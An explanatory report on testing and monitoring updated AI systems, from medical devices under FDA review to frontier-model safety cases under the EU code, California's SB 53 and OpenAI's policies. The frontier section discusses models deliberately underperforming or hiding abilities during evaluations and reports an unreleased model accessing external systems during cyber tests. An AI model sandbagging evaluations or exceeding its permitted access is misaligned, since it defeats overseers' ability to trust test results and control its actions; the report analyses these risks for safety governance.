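If the company releases a new version every month, it will have released about eight newer versions before the test of the faulty one is complete. The hospital sees about 43 patients with a blockage each month, and would expect to miss two of them at the old rate and three or four at the new one. A test on one month of data would detect the decline only about 13% of the time.

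Larger declines are much easier to find:

| Miss rate rises from 5% to | Patients needed | Weeks at one hospital | Extra misses by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 | 310 | 31 |
| 8% | 380 | 38 | 11 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 7 |
| 20% | 27 | 3 | 4 |

Surprisingly, the smallest decline in the table causes the most extra misses before anyone can detect it, because it lasts so much longer.

Ten patients a week is also a generous assumption. The whole hospital network sees only 220 such patients a year, so it would need about 21 months to reach 380. At the network's prevalence of 5.7%, that would mean comparing the software's output with the right answer for about 6,700 patients. Checking the results every week, instead of once at the end, requires an anytime-valid test, which needs more patients.

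Despite the eight replacements, the test can still detect a fault that later versions inherit, because their misses add up and eventually set off the alarm. The hospital won't know which update caused the problem unless it recorded the versions. If only one version was faulty, the hospital has one or two extra misses that month and probably never finds out. Across 100 hospitals of the same size, that version would cause about 130 extra misses.

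### Pooling hospitals and recording versions

Nine hospitals that pool their results would collect the 380 patients in a month. Pooling matters even more for software that many hospitals use. Suppose 100 hospitals run the faulty version and keep it until somebody detects the problem. If only one of them monitors its results, detection takes 38 weeks, during which the 100 hospitals have about 1,140 extra misses. If all of them pool their results, they have enough patients in under three days, after about 11 extra misses. (In practice, the right answers would take longer than that to arrive.)

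The hospitals also need to know which version produced each result. Suppose 20 hospitals share their data, but only ten have installed the update. Without version records, the overall miss rate appears to rise from 5% to 6.5%, and the hospitals need about 1,420 patients, or seven weeks, to detect the increase. An analyst who has version records can look only at the ten updated hospitals and detect the problem in just under four weeks. If the next update is due after a month, version records could let the company find the fault before it replaces the version.

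These figures treat the old miss rate of 5% as known. If the analyst also has to estimate it from the hospitals that still use the old version, the comparison needs about 830 patients for each version, or just over eight weeks.

Pooling results across hospitals can hide a failure at one of them. If one hospital out of ten buys a new scanner and its miss rate rises to 8%, the pooled rate rises only to 5.3%. Detecting that increase in the pooled data would take more than 33,000 patients, or over six years, whereas the affected hospital could detect its own increase in 38 weeks. A good system would check both the pooled data and each hospital separately, and correct for the additional tests.

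Recording the version is technically easy. *A global log for medical AI (2025)* proposes that every use of a medical AI model create a record with nine fields, including the model, its inputs and outputs, and what happened to the patient. In one of its four trial deployments, which were in the United States, Switzerland and Vietnam, the records showed that a model that predicted missed appointments got worse during severe weather. *AI Morbidity and Mortality (2026)*, a framework for investigating failures, proposes that hospitals establish the verified version, its release date and any local settings. The settings matter because two hospitals with the same version may use different alert thresholds.

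### FDA's questions and ECRI's project

FDA knows that it lacks this kind of information. In September 2025, its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. FDA observed that companies mostly test such devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures to use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer look and how to respond when performance falls. It also asked how users' behaviour affects performance over time and what had stopped organizations from monitoring. FDA stated that it was not proposing any policy.

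The responses disagreed about who should do the monitoring. MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies opposed universal new requirements. Industry groups told FDA that quality rules already require companies to monitor feedback, handle complaints and improve their products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. A company could build good monitoring within those rules, but a system that starts from complaints will miss a rise from 5% to 8% for the same reasons that adverse event reports do.

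In November 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the nonprofit safety organization ECRI, announced a contract with FDA to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals. ECRI (2026) published its own announcement on December 3. The framework is meant to measure the devices' performance over time, and ECRI is to develop it with hospitals that use them. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI was still looking for hospitals. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of participants. The monitoring system is still only a plan, so regulators cannot yet rely on it.

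ECRI also has a separate network through which health care providers report problems with devices. It extended this network to AI errors in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*) and has started to receive reports. These reports may reveal conspicuous failures sooner, but they depend on someone noticing an individual error. The FDA project could detect more if the participating hospitals record the software version and the correct answer for every patient, including those for whom the software raised no alert.

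FDA researchers are working on some of the necessary tools, including methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, monitoring drift and evaluating a model across several hospitals. In federated evaluation, each hospital tests the model on its own patients and shares only the results, so patients' scans would not have to move to a central database.

### When surveillance comes in time

Surveillance works best for large or long-lasting problems. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model that the Veterans Health Administration used nationwide, in which false positives increased over the years. Researchers found the increase by analysing the model's results, and a bound calculated before release could not have predicted it. Surveillance also complements a bound because it can detect failures that the test didn't cover, such as a malfunction on a scanner the company never tried or an alert that goes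 to the wrong phone.

Surveillance after release is a poor substitute for testing the same thing before release. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 380 patients with a blockage whether the company tests stored scans or waits for new ones, but only waiting exposes patients to the faulty version. New patients are more representative, but an alarm 38 weeks later does not help a stroke patient whose treatment came too late. FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring therefore makes sense only if the monitoring can find a decline before it has done much harm.

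A regulator could limit the harm from a bad update by requiring staged releases. Each monthly version would go to nine hospitals first, and to the other 91 only if it passed a test on the first month's patients. A version with an 8% miss rate would then cause about 12 extra misses before the decision instead of 130. About one in five such versions would still pass, and the other hospitals would get every improvement a month late. Detecting a rise in the miss rate to 6% in the same month would take 72 hospitals, so a regulator worried about declines that small would have to slow the updates or rely on a larger test before release.

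## Medical devices built on models that others update

A device maker can stage a release only if it decides when its product changes. The maker of a stroke alert does, but some devices run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The developer can replace the model for all its customers at once, and the device may then give different answers even though its maker has changed nothing.

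Suppose a company sells an app that gives free-text answers to heart patients' questions about symptoms and medicines. Before release, clinicians judge its answers to 1,000 questions and find 30 of them unsafe, which gives an upper bound of about 4.1% on the rate of unsafe answers. If the developer of the underlying model replaces it a week later, patients are using an app that nobody has tested.

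Few such products have gone through FDA so far. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, about 1,450 AI devices have been authorized, and none appears to use generative AI, which produces new text or images. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, describes a partial exception, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model only for conversation and otherwise follows a fixed protocol.

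### Which parts can change

The foundation model is only one of several parts that affect what the app tells a patient:

| Part | What it does | Example of a change | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Writes the answers | A newer version replaces the old one | The model's developer |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | The app has to give shorter answers | The device maker |
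| Retrieval data | Supplies documents for the model to consult | A new treatment guideline replaces an old one | The device maker or the documents' publisher |
| Safety filters | Block some questions or answers | The filter starts to block questions about overdoses | Either company |

These parts also interact. Suppose the old model was too reassuring about chest pain, so the maker added an instruction to be cautious. A new model that is already cautious might follow the same instruction and send nearly everyone to the emergency department. Each company could have tested its own part properly without finding the problem.

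FDA wants makers to test the finished device as patients or doctors will use it, not just the foundation model. This is sensible, but a change to any part can then invalidate the test, and the maker may not know that it needs a new one. Lenz points out that under FDA's quality rules, design changes trigger new verification after release, but these devices can also drift without any distinct change.

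### FDA's discussion paper

FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. It contains 26 questions for the public and no rules. FDA states on the paper's web page that it is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't propose any change in policy. The paper leaves open whether FDA already has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes, while those for controls after release may need new powers.

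Final guidance on generative AI devices could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the new discussion paper with FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, which preceded the main guidance by several years. FDA finished its guidance on change plans in December 2024, so at the same pace it would finish the generative AI guidance in 2032. In the meantime, FDA may set policy through individual decisions, as it did with the earliest change plans.

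The paper suggests judging risk by how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Independence ranges from giving general information, through directing someone to act, to acting under supervision or alone. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high even though the patient makes the adjustment. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection carries less risk than ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

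A device's position on the two axes would influence how much evidence its maker needs. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify the evidence for each level of risk, or how the levels relate to the existing legal classes of device. So the heart app's maker can tell that its app would face closer scrutiny than a poison ivy app, but not how many questions it must test the app on or how many unsafe answers the app may give.

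The evidence would come in two stages, loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. In the first, benchmarking, the maker runs the device on standard tests of safety, clinical skill and consistency, with pass marks fixed beforehand. The tests check, for example, whether the device recognizes an emergency, stays within its purpose when a user tries to manipulate it, and gives consistent answers to reworded questions. In the second, clinical confirmation, the maker tests the device under realistic conditions. The maker might use past patients' questions, actors who play patients, or a shadow deployment, in which the device runs in a clinic but nobody acts on its output. Some devices might need a prospective trial.

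After release, the maker would repeat the benchmarks against the same thresholds, on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could also review samples of real conversations, and the maker could monitor for drift. The law firm WSGR adds that FDA is asking whether other AI systems could do some of this monitoring, and how to evaluate those systems.

### Who approves a change to the model

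The FDA has not settled who should approve changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options ranging from a note in the maker's own quality records to FDA authorization before the change takes effect. A predetermined change control plan would be an intermediate option.

Such plans are an awkward fit because the maker has to describe changes in advance without knowing what the next foundation model will do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also identifies a tension here. A plan could permit any successor model that passes the agreed benchmark, but the successor might also interpret photographs of heart tracings, which the benchmark never tested. If the maker blocked photographs and kept the app to its original task, the plan would cover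 a new model doing that same task, which is much closer to what FDA already accepts.

Device makers also know little about the models they buy. To help, FDA suggests voluntary master files, in which a foundation model's developer would confidentially give the agency information such as the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing it. The file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

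A master file could spare reviewers from asking fifty device makers the same questions about one model. It would help less with updates, because reviewers can learn little from a description of the old model about how the heart app will behave with the new one. The commitment to announce updates is probably the most useful item, but the developer could decline to make it. FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics suggests that openness could give a developer an advantage over its competitors, which is plausible if enough medical companies choose models on that basis.

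### What the commenters want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) drew on feedback from device makers, foundation model providers and health systems for its comment. It supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It warns that if small differences led to very different requirements, "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk." It also objects to treating a device as riskier simply because patients use it, and thinks the assessment should depend instead on whether adequate safeguards apply before an output influences a clinical decision.

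The Chamber also wants FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions instead of "broad claims of generalized 'competency'". Statistical guarantees would work better for such tests, because a maker can bound how often an app fails to send people with warning signs of a heart attack to hospital. An error rate for general medical competence would require first deciding which tasks it includes and how much each one counts.

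Provider groups are more concerned with who is responsible. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want technology companies to be accountable for safety and performance, because the companies that make the tools are best placed to evaluate them. This is a persuasive argument against leaving evaluation to individual doctors. It is less helpful when one company makes the app and another makes the model, since the app's maker can test the product but may not know that the model has changed. Under FDA's master file proposal, the app's maker would still have to prove safety.

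Device companies have generally wanted less from regulators than patients, clinicians and hospitals have. In an earlier consultation, the hospital association AHA wrote that bias, hallucinations and drift were "not yet fully accounted for in existing medical device frameworks." *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a similar split after an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. The device industry group AdvaMed said FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. The doctors' association AMA has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting innovation.

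### Which questions to test

The heart app's 4.1% bound is valid if the 1,000 questions are a random sample of what patients will ask, the app answers each one once, and the clinicians judge every answer correctly. All three conditions are harder to meet for free text than for brain scans.

Before release, the maker has no record of what patients will ask the app. Clinicians or another AI model can write test questions, but real patients misspell drug names and leave out important symptoms. The maker can get a random sample of real questions only once people use the app, or during a shadow deployment. Public benchmarks are also a problem because the foundation model may have seen the questions and answers in training. A secret test set is safer, but the maker usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers to run the test, so the contract needs to forbid the developer from training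 on them.

Conversations are harder still to test, because the maker can reuse a patient's opening question but can't replay the rest. The patient's second message was a reply to the old model's answer, so if the new model asks about breathlessness and the old one didn't, the record contains no reply. An actor or a simulator has to play the patient, and a simulator that describes symptoms unusually clearly will make the app look safer than it is.

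### Answers that vary

Language models often give different answers to the same question, but this alone doesn't invalidate the bound. If the maker draws questions at random and runs each one once, the result still estimates how often a random patient gets an unsafe answer.

Repeating the questions helps less than one might expect. With n questions and m answers to each, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is

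√(V₁/n + V₂/(nm))

where V₁ is the variation in failure rates between questions and V₂ is the average variation between answers to the same question. Suppose 6% of questions produce an unsafe answer half the time and the rest never do, so the average failure rate is 3%. With 1,000 questions and one answer each, the standard error is 0.54 percentage points. Ten answers to each question lower it to 0.39 points, but 10,000 different questions would lower it to 0.17. A company that treated ten answers to each of 1,000 questions as 10,000 independent cases would state a margin less than half as wide as it should be.

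Asking each question repeatedly can still be worthwhile, because products with the same average failure rate can fail in very different ways. In this example, about 6% of questions would produce at least one unsafe answer in ten attempts. If every question instead had a 3% chance of failure on each attempt, 26% would produce at least one. The maker could fix the first app by finding and blocking the dangerous questions, but that wouldn't work for the second.

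### Graders who make mistakes

When graders judge an app's answers, the statistical bound applies to the rate of answers they flag, which can differ from the rate of unsafe answers. If graders notice only 60% of unsafe answers and raise no false alarms, 30 flagged answers in 1,000 imply a true rate of about 5%, and the upper bound rises from 4.1% to about 6.8%. If they wrongly flag 1% of safe answers, even an app that gives no unsafe answers will appear to fail about 1% of the time, and its maker could never show a lower rate without correcting for false alarms.

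An update can also change how often the graders are wrong. Suppose the old version gives unsafe answers 5% of the time and graders catch 60% of them, so the recorded rate is 3%. The new version gives unsafe answers 6% of the time, but its answers are more convincing, so graders catch only 45% of the unsafe ones. Its recorded rate is 2.7%, so it appears to be an improvement. The maker therefore has to check the graders again on the new version's answers.

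Expert graders are expensive, so companies want AI models to do most of the grading. Innolitics suggests having people label 1,000 reports, for example, and training a model to judge the rest. It also proposes audits by engineers and radiologists, with an acceptance rate above 95%. If that means auditors agree with more than 95% of the verdicts, the test is too weak to catch rare failures. When 3% of answers are unsafe, a grader that calls every answer safe is right 97% of the time and would pass.

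The maker can correct for the AI grader's errors by having experts also grade a random sample, as in the monitoring method described earlier. The benefit depends on the AI grader's accuracy. Suppose an AI model grades 10,000 answers and experts grade 1,000. If the model catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 0.2% of safe ones, the margin of error is about half what it would be with the expert grades alone. If it catches only 60% and wrongly flags 1%, the margin shrinks by only about a tenth.

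The maker can still compare two versions on open-ended text by giving both the same questions and comparing the grades, although DISCERN, the protocol that saves labels when versions agree, excludes such text. But when answers vary, even two runs of the same version will disagree. If failures are concentrated as in the example above, the runs disagree on 3% of questions, and by the formula for paired tests the maker needs about 1,900 questions for a margin of 1 point. If failures are spread evenly, it needs about 3,600.

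These numbers seem manageable for common errors, so a statistical bound can be informative here. It needs a longer description than a bound for a stroke alert, covering the model version, the prompt, the retrieval data, the filters, the source of the questions and the graders' measured error rates.

### Less evidence before release

Innolitics strongly supports an idea raised in FDA's paper, accepting less certainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release measures one version in one test population, while monitoring can detect failures that nobody could have predicted. It also says early studies can bankrupt companies before they have earned anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies, but it has a point about third-party models, because the model's developer may replace the studied version soon after release.

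As with the stroke alert, though, postponing the test doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. If the heart app's maker tests 300 questions before release instead of 1,000 and finds 9 unsafe answers, the upper bound is 5.2% instead of 4.1%. To get back to 4.1%, clinicians have to grade about 700 more answers, and if those come from real conversations, about 21 patients will already have received unsafe advice. Shadow deployment would supply realistic questions without that harm, so it seems a better first source of the missing evidence.

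The paper's term "postmarket monitoring" also covers activities with different consequences for patients. If the maker repeats the benchmark before switching to a new model, no patient sees a version that fails it. If clinicians review conversations after the switch, they may find problems that the benchmark missed, but some patients will already have followed the advice. A regulator could reasonably accept a smaller study in return for a commitment to test each new model before the switch, but should be much more reluctant to do so in return for a commitment to review conversations afterwards, at least where a single wrong answer could kill someone.

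### Freezing, testing and notice

The simplest way to preserve a bound is to freeze the model. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate version pinning, under which the developer keeps supplying one fixed version. A maker could also run its own copy of a model that the developer has published. Either arrangement removes the largest source of unplanned change, but the maker still has to update the retrieval data when treatment guidelines change, and the developer may alter the filters around a pinned model. Developers also eventually retire old versions, so pinning usually only postpones the switch to a new one.

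Testing each new model provides fresh evidence and lets patients benefit from improvements. But the maker needs access to both the old and new versions during the test, or patients will use the new one before the test is finished. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on each of 1,900 answers, grading takes 190 hours, or about a week for a panel of five. An overlap of a month would be enough for a prepared maker. The maker also needs a fallback if the new model fails, such as a right to stay on the old version for longer or a way to turn off the free-text answers and send patients to a nurse.

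Contractual notice is the weakest of the three by itself. The maker learns that its test has expired but gets no evidence about the new model. Notice is useful mainly because it makes the test possible. Hall Render recommends that companies also review their audit rights, version control and incident plans, which would help when a developer changes something without realizing that it matters to a medical product.

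As a backup, the maker could check for unannounced changes itself. In 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough. Suppose the heart app's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise on the first night, with about one false alarm a year, the maker would need to test the app on roughly 1,100 randomly chosen questions a night. Only an AI grader could grade that many answers every night, and the alarm might still come a day after patients started using the changed model.

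Pinning with a guaranteed overlap, followed by a test before each switch, is the best of these arrangements for a device whose errors could seriously harm someone. FDA could make it a condition of a change plan, and a developer could record its commitments in a master file. A small device maker may not have the bargaining power to get these terms from a large developer. FDA would then have good reason to refuse a change plan that relies on the bound, because the maker couldn't promise that patients would be using the version it tested.

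## When a new frontier model needs a new safety case

A company that builds a medical app on someone else's model can ask for notice of changes and time to test them, but the model's developer has to decide for itself whether its evidence about the old version still applies to the new one. For the most serious risks, many researchers want developers to present this evidence in a safety case. The developer would then have to determine which parts of the case an update invalidates.

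### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies once mainly had to show that they had followed set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, critics objected that such rules didn't make companies think through the safety of the whole system. A safety case instead has to argue that the system is safe enough, and reviewers assume it isn't until the argument convinces them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold.

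Engineers usually arrange a safety case as a tree. The top claim states what the system won't do and under what conditions. The sub-claims below it together imply the top claim, and each rests on evidence. A "defeater" is a doubt that would break one of these links, such as the possibility that a model hid an ability during a test. A good case lists its defeaters and answers them.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a numerical objective. They treat a risk as unacceptable if the system has at least a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Since nobody can measure that chance directly, they use an inability argument, which is that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it tried.

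Critics say safety cases give a false sense of assurance, and there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners think they do. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who favour using them, admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct one for a frontier model. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues explain in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that it is still unclear how far test results generalize, or whether future models might deliberately underperform.

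### A small safety case and what breaks it

Suppose a chatbot can answer questions but can't browse the web or run code. Its developer claims that it gives people without hacking experience no meaningful help in taking over a water company's control system. "Meaningful" here means raising a novice's chance of success by 10 percentage points or more. The case has four sub-claims:

1. **Attack steps.** The developer has identified the difficult steps that any such attack requires. The evidence is a study of past attacks and interviews with specialists.
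2. **Little help.** The model barely helps novices with those steps. In a trial, 100 novices with the model and 100 with only a search engine spend a week attacking a replica. Four in the first group succeed and three in the second, so the model might plausibly add up to about 6 points.
3. **Full ability.** The trial brought out everything the model can do. The novices used a version trained not to refuse, with prompts written by experts.
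4. **Nothing stronger.** Real users get nothing more powerful than the novices had. The evidence is a record of the available tools, the limit on reasoning and the security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

Each sub-claim has an obvious defeater. The specialists may have overlooked a route, the replica may be harder to attack than a real plant, the model may have recognized the trial and held back, or a thief may copy the weights and add tools. Updates introduce more doubts, but not in the same places:

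| Change | Attack steps | Little help | Full ability | Nothing stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Keep | Redo, unless quick tests show no change | Recheck | Keep |
| New tool, such as running code | Recheck | Redo with the tool | Redo with the tool | Rewrite |
| Longer reasoning budget | Keep | Redo at the new limit | Redo at the new limit | Rewrite |
| New generation | Recheck | Redo | Redo | Rewrite |

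The fourth sub-claim becomes false as soon as customers get a larger reasoning budget than the novices had. The reasoning budget is the amount of work a model may do before it answers. A developer might not think of raising it as an update, because the weights stay the same.

The effect of fine-tuning on a safety case depends on what the case relies on. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a team considering whether to train a model to refuse questions about stealing money from a bank. Neither a change to refusals nor a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) would affect the water case, because the novices already had a version that never refused. Quick tests should still confirm that the training changed nothing else. Both would matter a great deal if the case argued that the model was capable of helping but would refuse.

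A developer can avoid repeating the trial for every small change by including a buffer for later improvements. The sketch in the 2024 paper allows for a year of better prompts and supporting software, and for further training with about 10% of the original training computation. Once updates exceed the buffer, the developer has to prepare a new case. If each monthly fine-tune used 1% of the original computation, the buffer would last ten months. Because the developer counts from the tested version, small changes can't add up unnoticed. Computation is a crude measure of danger, though, since a short fine-tune on attack techniques could add more danger than a long one on poetry.

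With a new generation of model, the whole argument may fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, says that with the right tools Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. No version of the water case could hold for a model with that ability. The developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards stop attackers from using the ability. The old trial with novices would not support that argument, so the developer would need different evidence, such as attempts by skilled testers to get past the safeguards.

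### When the EU's code requires a new report

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed public rules on updates. Developers of the most capable models can choose to follow it as a way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that it goes far beyond current industry practice.

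A developer that signs the code must write a Model Report before putting a model on the market. The report must justify why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Those risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which amounts to a list of defeaters.

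The developer has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's abilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per answer.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or companies have built it into different products.
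- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong, or test methods have improved materially.

The last two can apply to a model whose weights haven't changed. If someone published a prompting method that doubled models' scores on hacking exercises, the developer of the water case would have to reconsider that case.

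If a developer's deliberate change triggers an update, the developer has to finish the full risk assessment and the new report before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has a "reasonable amount of time". Developers also have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, will lose that status to a more capable one within a month, or counts as no more dangerous than an earlier one.

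The evidence must include tests in which the testers try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer looks for such evaluators and can't find any. The code suggests at least 20 business days, or about a month, for most evaluations, so a developer that materially changed its model every month would be testing almost continuously.

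Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the developer sets its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based mainly on what a model can do, with a safety margin and at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The developer sends its report to the European AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, and sends any updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer if it first sends a shorter version. The code doesn't require the Office's approval before release.

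### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

The code lets a developer do less if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Three conditions must hold for each risk: the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen; the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error; and no known differences, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, could materially increase the risk.

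The developer must still assess the model, but it doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies for every risk it poses, the six-monthly update is no longer required either. This seems sensible for minor updates, because the few qualified evaluators can spend their time on models with new abilities.

The comparison works like a non-inferiority test, except that the model has to score low enough rather than high enough. A careless test therefore helps the developer, whereas it tends to hurt the maker of a stroke alert. Weak prompts, a short time limit or a bug in the testing software could all make a dangerous model look as harmless as its predecessor. A model that deliberately underperformed would also pass. The code requires developers to minimize both problems, but the developer judges whether it has succeeded, since a model that passes is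 exempt from outside testing.

Whether a new model needs a new safety case depends heavily on what counts as a negligible margin. Suppose the reference model solves 40 of 100 hacking exercises and the new one solves 49 of another 100. The difference isn't statistically significant, so a developer might attribute it to measurement error, but the results are also compatible with the new model being 20 points better. Under the code, developers should allow for measurement error with a sufficiently wide safety margin. Properly read, this means the uncertainty from a small test should count against the developer.

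Small differences can also add up over a series of comparisons, as in bio-creep. A model can serve as a reference if it has been through the full assessment, the developer has judged its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its report. The code doesn't exclude a model that itself qualified by comparison with an earlier one. If each new model solves 2 percentage points more of the exercises than the last, and the developer treats each increase as minor, the share solved rises from 40% to 60% after ten models. Outside evaluators may not have tested any of the ten.

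The developer's risk tiers limit this drift because they are defined by absolute scores, not by changes from the previous model. If a tier begins at 55%, the eighth model crosses into it. Below that tier, however, the developer doesn't have to compare a new model with the first one in the chain. The simplest remedy would be to require comparison with the last model that outside evaluators tested, which takes little extra work if the developer has kept that model or its results.

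A chain of reference models also carries errors from one assessment to the next. When a reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a dangerous ability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped. If ten models depend on one another in sequence, a discovery about the first could call all the others into question.

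Models that were on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as references, even if nobody assessed them under the code, if the developer knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. The newest models are far more capable than these older ones, so this rule mainly helps developers of smaller models.

### American rules and OpenAI's safety cases

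California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. As TensorFeed summarizes it, the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The statute also requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one, but no state agency has to approve the report first. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

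The 2026 federal testing framework is nominally voluntary. OpenAI has called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. It also supports California bills that would build up independent safety assessment and set standards for AI auditors.

Much therefore depends on the developers' own policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve. Companies typically commit to testing for dangerous abilities during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI also has a document relating its practices to the European code and the Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has to update its reports if a model's abilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. These conditions closely follow the European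 triggers.

OpenAI has gone furthest in adopting safety cases by name, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began rewriting its safety rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any such run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

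*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes who would check these documents. The team responsible for the training run argues that its training methods, containment and monitoring are adequate. A colleague from outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. After the team replies, senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the case. If somebody finds a new problem that could invalidate it, such as a security flaw, the company must pause every affected run.

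The dissenting report is a good idea that device regulators could adopt. A company that tests its own stroke alert has little reason to look for the scans on which the new version does worst, but a colleague whose job is to find those scans would look for them.

According to 卜, OpenAI was already following these guidelines internally when it published them. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards that begin well before release. OpenAI keeps models in sandboxed environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely while its staff use them. Device regulators need such early safeguards less, because an unreleased stroke alert can't hurt anyone, whereas a model that can break into other systems may do harm before release.

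Internal checks can stop an update. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported such a case in September. The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026). OpenAI was willing to give up a release, but it had also set the standard and judged the result. A regulator can't rely on every developer to be as strict, or on the same developer to stay that strict when a competitor is ahead.

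### No pass marks agreed in advance

The rules for devices and frontier models differ most in who agrees to the pass mark:

| | Who sets the pass mark | Who checks an update before release |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The maker, with FDA's agreement | The maker |
| EU code | The developer | The developer, plus outside evaluators unless an exemption applies |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer |
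| OpenAI's own rules | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff and leaders |

Unlike a predetermined change control plan, none of these frontier rules lets a developer agree with a regulator beforehand on which changes it may make and what results those changes must achieve. OpenAI's latest proposal comes somewhat closer. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.
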